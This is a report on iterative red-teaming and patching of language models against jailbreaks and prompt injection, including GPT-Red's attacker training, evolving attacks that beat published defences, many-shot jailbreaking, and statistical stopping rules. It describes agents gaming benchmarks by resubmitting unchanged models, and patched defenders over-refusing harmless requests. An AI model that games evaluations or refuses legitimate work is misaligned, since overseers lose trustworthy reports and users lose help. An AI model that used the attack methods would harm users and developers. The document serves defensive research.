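| TAP | 0.538 | 0.270 | 0.132 | 0.086 | 0.478 |
| AutoDAN | 0.564 | 0.216 | 0.099 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| PAP | 0.559 | 0.270 | 0.144 | 0.093 | 0.535 |
| Translation | 0.066 | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.088 | 0.103 |
| Average | 0.479 | 0.272 | 0.162 | 0.115 | 0.342 |

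Training on PAIR gave strong protection against PAIR but little against other attacks. Training on CHASE's own attacks gave broader protection, so patch coverage depends heavily on which attacks the defender is trained on. PAIR, which adapts to the defender's refusals, remained the most harmful of the five attacks. The translation attack became slightly more harmful than it was before any patching.

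Meanwhile, the loop's own attacker seemed to be winning. The share of its prompts that got an answer instead of a refusal rose from 0.51 in the first round to 0.62 and then 0.76. Yet the average harm score of its attacks fell from 0.47 to 0.24 and then 0.22. Both can be true because the harm score multiplies the share of prompts answered by the quality of the answers. With specificity and convincingness rated from 1 to 5, the results on one benchmark, BeaverTails, were

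$$\text{Round 1: } 0.52\times\frac{4.83+4.66-2}{8}\approx 0.49$$

$$\text{Round 3: } 0.82\times\frac{1.80+1.45-2}{8}\approx 0.13$$

By the third round, the attacker nearly always got a reply, but the replies contained almost nothing useful. Perhaps the attacker had learned to ask for less, or the defender had learned to answer vaguely. A developer who tracked only the share of prompts answered would have concluded that the patches were making the model less safe. The results were less encouraging on the other benchmark, JailbreakBench, where the attacker's harm score barely fell between the second round (0.311) and the third (0.306).

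### The price in refusals and quality

Training made CHASE's defender more robust but much less useful. After one round, its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation marked out of ten, fell from 7.42 to 5.50, with the largest losses in subjects that need reasoning. It refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but these came from the same collection as the harmless requests in its training. XSTest is harder because its 250 safe questions resemble dangerous ones. The defender answered 44.4% of them, and only 8% of those set in a game or a story. *CHASE* gives no such figures for the second and third rounds, when the defender was refusing attacks even more often.

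The paper defends this pattern by arguing that most real jailbreaks use fiction or role-play, so a model that refuses such requests blocks the most common route. But the pattern could also explain some of the protection against unfamiliar attacks more simply. If the lock-picking chatbot refused every request involving a story, it would resist many jailbreaks that its developers had never seen, but it would also refuse requests from novelists.

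Wang and colleagues' defender got worse at some tasks over the two rounds, although its average score on 11 benchmarks hardly changed (56.2 to 56.3). Its score fell by 7 points on school mathematics and by 6 on following instructions, but rose by 14 on one of the two programming tests. None of the benchmarks measured refusals of harmless requests.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* allows a fairer comparison because it reports results for several methods on the same seven-billion-parameter model. Self-RedTeam trains one model to both attack and defend, while AdvGame trains two separate models on pairs of better and worse outputs. The figures are percentages. WildJailbreak and DAN are collections of jailbreaks, and WildJailbreak also contains harmless requests that look suspicious.

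| Training | WildJailbreak attacks that worked | DAN attacks that worked | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | Safe XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 39.3 | 99.2 | 95.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 41.1 | 36.6 | 98.4 | 82.8 |
| AdvGame | 8.5 | 10.3 | 94.4 | 81.2 |
| AdvGRPO, small attacker | 31.7 | 25.7 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, larger attacker | 21.2 | 24.0 | 88.8 | 93.6 |

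AdvGame stopped the most attacks but refused nearly one in five safe XSTest questions. AdvGRPO answered almost all of those questions, but about a quarter of the DAN attacks still worked against it. The larger attacker produced a more robust defender, which also refused more harmless requests. All the trained models scored within two points of the original model on general knowledge.

The paper suggests that AdvGRPO's weakness on DAN came from its attacker, which settled on a few ways of framing a request. Methods for varying the attacker's wording did not help, because the attacker could change its wording and still use the same strategy.

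### GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red is an attacker trained mainly for prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues describe its training as the largest documented for safety, using about as much computation as the reinforcement learning behind a recent GPT-5 model. One step goes as follows:

1. Take a task from ordinary training, such as answering a question by searching the web, and choose a defender to carry it out. Give the attacker a harmful goal, such as getting private data sent to an outsider.
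2. Pause the defender where it is about to read outside material, and let the attacker edit one part of that material.
3. Let the attacker try drafts on the defender, see what the defender does with each, and revise.
4. Check the final attack automatically. It earns nothing if it breaks the rules, for instance by changing something that a real outsider could not control.
5. Resume the defender's work with the attack in place. Reward the attacker if it achieves its goal, and the defender if it resists and finishes the user's task.
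6. Update both models.

The fifth step gives the defender less incentive to over-refuse than jailbreak training does. Refusing is usually the right response when a user asks for something harmful, but a defender that encounters a malicious instruction in a web page should ignore it and continue the task. If it stops, it loses the reward for the task.

In smaller controlled runs, the attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender learned to resist a strategy, and the attacker then switched to another. Early in training, the attacker used crude attempts to override the defender's instructions. Later attacks were more elaborate, and some imitated the defender's private reasoning so that the defender treated the planted text as its own reasoning.

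Wallace and colleagues also matched attackers and defenders from different stages against each other. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones, whichever defender they faced, so there was no sign of cycling. An attacker trained against a frozen defender became better at beating that defender but worse against others.

When trained against a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders, especially ones with different strengths, rewarded it for probing each model's weaknesses. Attacks made for one of nine defenders often failed when the researchers replayed them against the other eight. This is consistent with AdvGRPO's results and suggests that training against varied defenders can make an attacker's methods more varied.

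OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that the finished GPT-Red attacker found a working injection against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from a public competition, compared with 13% for human competitors. Part of that lead came from its ability to test drafts on the target. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans without this access and much better with it. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also tricked a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office into selling an expensive item for 50 cents.

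### How much of GPT-5.6's test was held out

OpenAI used the finished GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, then used GPT-Red again to test the trained model. Some of the tests were therefore newer to the model than others.

| Test | Who made the attacks | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that imitate the model's reasoning | A specialised earlier attacker | Individual attacks | 95.9% resisted, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
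| Strongest attacks, unseen datasets and coding tasks | GPT-Red | Stronger attacks or different tasks | Between 50% and 89% resisted |
| Repeat of the public competition | GPT-Red, attacking live | Scenarios and goals | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Original competition attacks | People | Attackers and scenarios | All resisted |

The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% shows that training works very well against a known type of attack. The middle range of results is better evidence of how well it works against new ones. To test strong attacks, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept one dataset from each area and all the agentic coding tasks out of training. Between 11% and almost half of the attacks still succeeded, depending on the test, although errors in the automatic scoring made a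 perfect result impossible.

GPT-Red could adapt its drafts to GPT-5.6 in the repeated competition, so its success rate of under 4% is stronger evidence of robustness than a result from replaying old attacks. But that rate is an average over attempts, and an attacker with a 4% chance on each of 50 independent tries would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The test left out the other safeguards in OpenAI's products, which would make a real attack harder.

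GPT-Red finished training before it attacked GPT-5.6, so its weights never adapted to the new model. In the Go experiments, further training made beaten adversaries effective again. The corresponding test would be to train GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 and repeat the competition. OpenAI plans to train stronger attackers, and their success against GPT-5.6 would be more informative than any figure in the table.

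Only the human attacks in the table came from attackers who had no part in the patches. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. The automatic judge classified one as successful, but the researchers inspected it and found that this was a mistake. However, people wrote these attacks for earlier models and could not revise them for GPT-5.6. The human attacks had also been far less effective than GPT-Red's against GPT-5.1.

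OpenAI reports that the training did not affect ordinary capabilities and that the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests. It gives no refusal rates, so outsiders cannot compare them with those of the smaller loops.

### Later models and outside tests

The improvement varied by type of attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger version of the model, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded more often when they came through tools and outside content.

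Robustness to jailbreaks improved less. *GPT-5.6* (OpenAI, 2026), which covers the August versions for ChatGPT, reports a perfect score on a set of known injections, but recent predecessors had scored at least 99.8%, so the test no longer helps compare models. Against multi-turn jailbreaks, the August models were only about as robust as their predecessors. GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks, so the resulting patches may not cover them. OpenAI ran these tests at low reasoning settings and calls the jailbreak results directional.

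OpenAI runs a separate search for jailbreaks that work across many requests, and spent over 700,000 GPU-hours on it for GPT-5.6. It used the results to widen the coverage of the safeguards around the model, which include classifiers that read the model's internal activations. OpenAI also reproduces, fixes and retests jailbreaks that people report after release.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to both jailbreaks and prompt injections. OpenAI attacked it with newer automated attackers and retested earlier jailbreaks, which is a sensible check for cycling. The overview also reports fewer unnecessary refusals. It gives no success rates, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

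Some evidence comes from outside the laboratories. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, described a public challenge to make an email assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 reveal a secret. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts. If those attempts were a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate would probably be below 0.05%, but a skilled and persistent attacker would not choose attacks at random. The assistant also had written rules against following instructions in emails, so training may not be the only reason the attacks failed. Willison concluded that the laboratories' training makes injections much harder, but still advised against using such systems where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

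### Whether the loops are converging

*CHASE* interprets its shrinking gains as a sign that the game is converging. The average harm score on the five unfamiliar attacks fell by 0.207 in the first round, 0.110 in the second and 0.047 in the third. If each later round achieved half the reduction of the one before, the score would level off at about 0.07. That would be a large improvement on the initial 0.479, but some attacks would still beat the model. Three rounds are too few to know whether the pattern would continue.

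Gains can also shrink because the attacker has too little to learn from. MART stopped for this reason, and Wang and colleagues' attacker made much less progress after the first patch left it with few successes. More computation or a more varied set of opponents might restart the loop. GPT-Red's training is the best evidence for this, since its attacker kept finding new strategies after the defender learned to resist the old ones.

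The evidence for real progress is strongest for prompt injection, where GPT-5.6 improved against live attacks in unfamiliar scenarios as well as against old attacks. For jailbreaks, the loops have clearly reduced the harm from several unfamiliar attacks on small models, sometimes while causing many more unwanted refusals. Neither result shows an attack-and-patch loop reaching the point where a newly trained attacker finds no successful attacks.

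### Why the knowledge remains

None of these experiments measures whether a capability was removed. An agent must still be able to send a file or run a command when the user asks, so a patch against prompt injection usually has no capability to remove and instead teaches the agent whose instructions to follow.

Jailbreak training concerns knowledge that a developer might want to delete, but it rewards the model for refusing to share that knowledge. CHASE and AdvGRPO freeze the original weights and train only an *adapter*, a small set of additional weights. Switching off the adapter restores the original model, and AdvGRPO does this during training whenever it uses the original for comparison. Merging the adapter into the original weights would remove this option, but further training might still undo the refusals. *Learning to Attack and Defend* cites earlier work that removed the safety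 training from many language models using a single harmful prompt and a few steps of reinforcement learning.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that its refusals can become stricter for users flagged as high-risk, while other users keep access to more of its abilities in areas that have both harmful and legitimate uses. These safeguards depend on the model retaining those abilities, since a model that had lost them could not help either group.

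## Measuring progress and deciding when to stop

Developers who run an attack-and-patch loop usually measure progress by the attack success rate in each round. This rate falls if the patches are eliminating bypasses, but it also falls if the patches have moved the remaining bypasses out of the attacker's reach, or if the attacker is getting weaker. The attacker may weaken because it now succeeds too rarely to learn anything, as happened to MART's attacker.

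Suppose the testers of the lock-picking chatbot achieve 60% of their goals in the first round, 30% in the second and 10% in the third. The company can't tell from these figures whether to stop. To find out, it has to vary the attacker and the model one at a time.

### Four tests

A developer who has saved every version of the attacker and the defender can run four tests:

1. Run every attacker against every defender, as Tseng and colleagues did with their Go programs. This shows whether late attackers have become weaker and whether old attacks have started working again.
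2. Train a fresh attacker from scratch against the latest defender. An attacker that has been through many rounds may be stuck refining an idea that no longer works, while a new one can start somewhere else.
3. Give the attacker a larger budget, such as more attempts per goal or more training. If success keeps rising with the budget, bypasses remain and have only become rarer.
4. Give the attacker wider access, such as a description of the defence, its internal scores or the model's weights. For unlearning, this means a relearning attack, with a never-trained baseline for comparison.

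The table shows the pattern to expect in each case.

| What happened | Saved attackers and defenders | Fresh attacker | Larger budget | Wider access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loop terminated | The latest defender beats every attacker | Fails | Fails | Fails, if the loop was meant to cover such access |
| The attacker weakened | Late attackers do worse even against early defenders | Succeeds | Succeeds more often | Succeeds |
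| The loop is cycling | Some early attackers beat the latest defender | Succeeds, often with an old method | Succeeds more often | Succeeds |
| New variants keep arriving | Defenders beat old attackers but lose to newer ones | Succeeds with a new variant | Succeeds more often | Succeeds |
| The weakness moved | The latest defender beats every attacker | Fails if it searches in the same way | May still fail | Succeeds if the access reaches the weakness |

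Even with all four tests, displacement can be mistaken for termination if nobody tries the kind of access that exposes the weakness. For example, a larger prompt search might never have revealed the text-free route to erased concepts that TINA+ used.

### Reading the results

The numbers below are invented. Each is the percentage of 100 harmful goals that an attacker achieved. The first three attackers come from the loop, in the order the developer trained them. For each of the last two rows, the developer trained a separate new attacker against every model.

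| Attacker | Unpatched model | After patch 1 | After patch 2 | After patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Second | 56 | 30 | 4 | 3 |
| Third | 35 | 18 | 10 | 2 |
| New | 62 | 50 | 42 | 38 |
| New, with the weights | 64 | 61 | 60 | 59 |

The developer sees 60, 30 and 10 inside the loop, then 2 when the third attacker tries the final model. Most people would probably decide to stop based on these figures alone.

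The first attacker never recovers after patch 1, so there is no sign of cycling. The third attacker achieves only 35 goals against the unpatched model, where the first achieved 60. It also does badly against the model it trained against, with 10 goals compared with 42 for a new attacker, so specialisation does not explain its weakness. Much of the apparent progress in the third round therefore came from a poor attacker.

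The new attackers give a better measure of what the patches achieved. Their success fell from 62 to 38, a real improvement but far short of the drop to 2 measured in the loop. For attackers with the weights, success fell only from 64 to 59, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 100 goals. The patches made bypasses harder to find through the chat window but left most of them available to attackers with the weights.

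### New attacks on published defences

Developers often skip these tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested new attacks on twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of these defences, the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

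The researchers used general attack methods and adapted them to each defence. One attacker was a language model trained by reinforcement learning. Another evolved its prompts over many generations, with a language model suggesting the changes. A third used gradients. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successful attacks by hand in case they had only fooled the automatic judge.

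Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, are meant to keep a model focused on the user's request. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after any outside material. Attacks from a fixed set of injections succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the evolving attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model on examples of injections, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed set to 96% with the evolving attack.

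MetaSecAlign and two similar defences resemble a loop that stopped early, because their developers collected attacks and trained on them but did not keep searching for new attacks on the trained model. Nasr and colleagues compare this with early work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of altered images gave little protection and only generating new attacks during training helped. Even that does not guarantee protection, since Data Sentinel, a detector trained with a min-max objective, also failed. The attacker got the protected model to do a different task from the one the user had set, and the model did it with over 80% accuracy, about the same as an undefended model.

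One result isolates the effect of telling an attacker how a defense works. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless substitute for the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action both times. The evolving attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of this design and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. A developer who kept the design secret during testing would have underestimated what an informed attacker could do.

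The measured success rate also depended on the attacker. On a subset of the scenarios, the evolving attack succeeded 69% of the time, while people succeeded in every case. A developer who relied on the algorithm would therefore have missed almost a third of the cases that could be broken. The comparison pools many people's efforts against one algorithm, so it doesn't show that a typical person is the better attacker.

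Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten. They did not study how difficult this was, so their success rates can't show whether a defence made attacks slower or more expensive. They do say that filters are still useful for blocking unsophisticated attackers.

### Progress on one benchmark

A developer can also overfit to the test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents propose ways to train small language models out of problems such as deception and vulnerability to jailbreaks. For up to 48 hours, the agents repeatedly trained a model and received its benchmark scores, but they never saw the test questions.

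The researchers measured progress as the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that training closed:

$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{original score}}{1-\text{original score}}$$

If a model resists 40% of attacks before training and 70% afterwards, training has closed half the gap to full resistance. A negative value means the model resists fewer attacks than it did before training.

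When the agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap. The same method widened the gap by 11.9% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and closed only 2.0% of it on a third. If the developer had used only the first benchmark, the loop would have looked like a success.

Chen and colleagues repeated this with jailbreaks on a larger scale. Each of three teams of eight agents tried to improve scores on one benchmark, and together the teams trained and scored 453 methods. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. When they tested each team's winner on three refusal benchmarks that the team had not used, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

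Scoring the agents on a single benchmark also encouraged them to make the model refuse too much. On HarmBench, the methods that failed a check for unnecessary refusals closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. In the worst case, a model answered 6% of harmless requests, when the check required 58%.

These were side experiments, and the main results are more encouraging. When agents worked on three to five varied benchmarks for each problem, their leading methods for all ten problems also improved the score on an unseen benchmark. The agents were trying to raise a geometric mean, which is zero if any one benchmark fails to improve, so a large gain on one benchmark couldn't make up for a failure on another. A developer running a loop could score patches the same way across different kinds of attack, and still keep some attacks out of the loop.

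Chen and colleagues also give some evidence about when to stop. For prompt injection and deception, they tested methods from different parts of the ranking, each in 100 simulated conversations where another model tried to provoke the behaviour. For prompt injection, the harm score was 7.8 for a method near the bottom, 5.6 at the tenth percentile, 2.5 near the middle and 2.1 for the winner. For deception, the scores at the same positions were 8.1, 7.0, 5.4 and 5.7. Most of the reduction in harm had therefore come by the middle of the ranking, although benchmark scores kept rising.

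The researchers can't say why. Perhaps there was nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, or the small models had reached their limit. With only four methods per problem, slow improvement is also possible. Still, a developer who sees the loop's own score rise while scores on unfamiliar tests stay flat has good reason to change the attacks before running another round.

### When longer attacks still work

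A patch that doesn't stop an attack may still make it harder to carry out. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) measured this for an attack that fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions. The model tends to continue the pattern. Five such exchanges had no effect on Claude 2.0 in several tests, but 256 worked consistently.

If $n$ is the number of exchanges and $P$ the probability of a harmful reply, the results follow a power law:

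$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P]=C\,n^{-\alpha}+K$$

The left side is large when a harmful reply is improbable. $C$ sets how resistant the model is at the start, $\alpha$ sets how quickly that resistance falls as exchanges are added, and $K$ is a floor that remains however long the prompt is. When $K$ is zero, the equation is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with its height set by $C$ and its slope by $\alpha$.

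The researchers fine-tuned a model to give harmless replies to attacks with up to ten exchanges, and then tested it with up to 30. They also tried reinforcement learning. Both raised the line and left its slope largely unchanged. A longer prompt could therefore undo the patch. With $K$ at zero, the number of exchanges needed for the same chance of success rises from $n$ to

$$n'=n\left(\frac{C_{\text{new}}}{C_{\text{old}}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

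For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.5 and a patch doubles $C$, the attacker needs four times as many exchanges. That could be enough protection if the model accepts only short prompts. But Anil and colleagues note that the longest prompt a model could accept grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023. They also found that combining this attack with another kind of jailbreak could reduce the number of exchanges needed.

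A later experiment changed the slope as well. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on attacks with eight to 49 exchanges, or up to 65 when the exchanges were insults, and tested it on attacks with up to 48. On most of their datasets, adding exchanges no longer made a harmful reply more likely, and the longest attacks almost never worked. The model also refused fewer harmless requests than before.

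The two experiments used different models, so the cause of the difference isn't certain, but the length of the training attacks is a plausible explanation. Anil and colleagues tested attacks three times as long as any in their training data, while Ackerman and Panickssery's training data covered nearly the whole range they tested. On one dataset, the slope flattened but did not disappear, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the attack would start to work again at about 256 exchanges, or 32,000 tokens. That is four times the length they allowed but well within the 128,000 tokens that Meta specifies for Llama 3.1, so the estimate could be tested.

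*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) describes an attack that makes random changes to a request until one version works. Its success also follows a power law in the number of attempts. The curve's slope was similar for many models, but its height varied a great deal. The researchers could forecast the success rate from a tenth of the attempts.

Such forecasts can fail at larger budgets. The success rate is an average over easy and difficult requests. Attacks succeed on the easy ones first, and eventually the most difficult request in the test set determines the rest of the curve. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that at this point the share of requests on which attacks still fail stops following a power law and starts to fall exponentially, which is faster. A developer who extends the earlier trend would overestimate how well the model resists a patient attacker. The change comes later with a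 larger set of requests, so developers should report the size of the set with the forecast.

### Hours and dollars

For human attackers, the natural measure of effort is time. In 2023 Meta reported that its expert testers initially found 1.8 prompts per person per hour that made the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model break the rules. Over several rounds of testing and training, that rate fell to 0.45, so the average time per success rose from about half an hour to more than two hours. The figure is useful as history, but like any rate measured inside a loop, it can fall because testers run out of ideas.

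*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) shows how to check for this. Crowdworkers wrote sentences to fool a model that judges whether one statement follows from another, producing 550 examples in each of 20 rounds. The researchers retrained the model after each round in one version of the experiment and left it unchanged in a parallel version. The workers' success rate fell against the retrained model and stayed about level against the unchanged one. The fall therefore came from the training, since tired or uninspired workers would have done worse against both. The researchers stopped when scores on separate validation data began to level off, which is a better signal than the attackers' success rate.

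Microsoft's 2024 break-fix cycle for its Phi-3 models had no such control. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* reports that several rounds reduced harmful replies by 75% on average. The test used prompts from the same red team whose findings had guided the training, so the result mainly shows that the patches worked on problems Microsoft already knew about. A gradual role-play over several messages still got harmful content out of a later version, Phi-3.5-MoE, in all four languages tested.

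One test of the next model in the series, Phi-4, was also incomplete. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), the red team used an algorithm to find strings of characters that broke Phi-3-medium, and these strings did not work on Phi-4. A stronger test would be to run the algorithm again on Phi-4 itself to search for new strings that break it. The red team did spend two weeks attacking Phi-4 in other ways and found several problems, which Microsoft addressed with more training.

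The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert searched each system for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on many different harmful requests, here about biological misuse. Finding one in the first system took ten minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort, and required a new attack.

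This is substantial progress, but it comes from two systems and one heavily defended subject. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Basic public methods still worked on some recent models, and safeguards were often much easier to bypass for requests outside biology. The institute also found almost no connection between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. The effort the developer put into safeguards seemed to matter far more.

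The most recent time available is from May 2026. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's latest chatbot. This can't be compared directly with the seven hours for biology, because the target and subject were different. Expert time may also overstate the effort an attacker with good tools would need. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that creates universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

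Measuring the cost of an attack in dollars lets evaluators count human effort and computing together. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tried to jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. That figure is a minimum only for the attacks FAR.AI tried, and a better attack might cost much less.

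### What a clean test can establish

Suppose a developer decides to stop once 3,000 independent attempts have all failed. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all $n$ fail is $(1-p)^n$. The highest value of $p$ that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\quad\text{so}\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If 3,000 attempts produce no successes, the upper limit on the attack success rate is about 0.1%. At that rate, attackers who make a million attempts would succeed about 1,000 times. To lower the limit to one success in a million, the developer would need about three million attempts without a success.

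The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the 3,000 prompts are 30 ideas with 100 minor rewordings each, and the rewordings of an idea nearly always succeed or fail together, the test provides only about as much evidence as 30 independent attempts. The limit is then almost 10%.

A loop also gives a model more chances to pass by luck, because the developer patches it after each failure and starts the count again. Suppose the true success rate is 0.1% and the patches do nothing. Each new test still has a 5% chance of finding no successes. Over 20 tests, the chance that at least one finds none is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The developer would stop at the first such test and announce a result that was due to luck. The AI agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment discovered this trick on their own. Of the 39 methods that the researchers flagged for cheating, 26 involved resubmitting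 an unchanged model in the hope of a better score.

The developer can address this problem by setting the number of tests in advance and making each one stricter. If the developer allows 20 tests and wants at most a 5% chance of being misled overall, each test can have only a 0.25% chance of passing a model with a true rate of 0.1%. That takes about 6,000 attempts per test instead of 3,000.

The limit also implies a minimum average cost to the attacker. If each attempt costs $c$, an attacker who keeps trying will pay $c/p$ on average before succeeding. Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents. A developer who spends $300 on 3,000 attempts without a success has shown only that this attacker would have to spend at least about $100 on average. In general, showing with 95% confidence that an attack costs at least $X$ on average takes about $3X$ worth of failed attempts. Showing an average cost of at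 least $14,000 would take 420,000 failed attempts, at a cost of $42,000.

All these figures apply only to attacks drawn in the same way as the test. Prompt Sandwiching did well on a fixed set of injections, and a larger sample of similar injections would have given a tighter limit on their success rate, but not on the success rate of an attacker who searches differently. A sensible stopping rule therefore needs a clean result from several attackers, including at least one whose method played no part in developing the patches. It should also specify when testing will start again, for instance when someone publishes a new kind of attack.

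### Why patching can still be worthwhile

A developer who will probably never finish the loop may still have good reason to continue it. The easiest attack is usually one that has already been published, like the ten-minute jailbreak in the UK institute's comparison. Patching a published attack forces the next attacker to find a new one, which may take hours of expert work. The benefit lasts only until that attacker shares the result, so the speed of the next patch also matters.

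A slower attack is also easier to notice, because an attacker who needs thousands of attempts gives the company many chances to detect the pattern and close the account. A training patch alone can't do either, which is one reason to measure the whole system, including its monitoring, before deciding that a model with a few remaining bypasses is too dangerous to release.

Patches can also keep a useful system available. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and that the US government restricted it soon afterwards because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. The government lifted the restrictions after the problem was addressed, without requiring anyone to show that no other jailbreak existed, and users regained access on 1 July.

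The UK AI Security Institute argues that safeguards on today's leading models can only delay access to a dangerous ability, because it expects other developers to reach any given level of capability at falling cost. The delay can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about the ability but attackers can't easily use it. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare, for example by fixing software that the next generation of models could help people attack.

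The value of another round depends on how much harm one successful attack could do. If a successful injection makes an agent send a foolish email, raising the attacker's cost from $1 to $300 may be enough to make the attack unprofitable. If one success could help somebody make a biological weapon, even $14,000 is a small obstacle for a determined group. The developer would then need other barriers too, or would have to keep the knowledge out of the model. Delay is also worth much less for a model whose weights are public, because the developer can't patch copies people have already downloaded.
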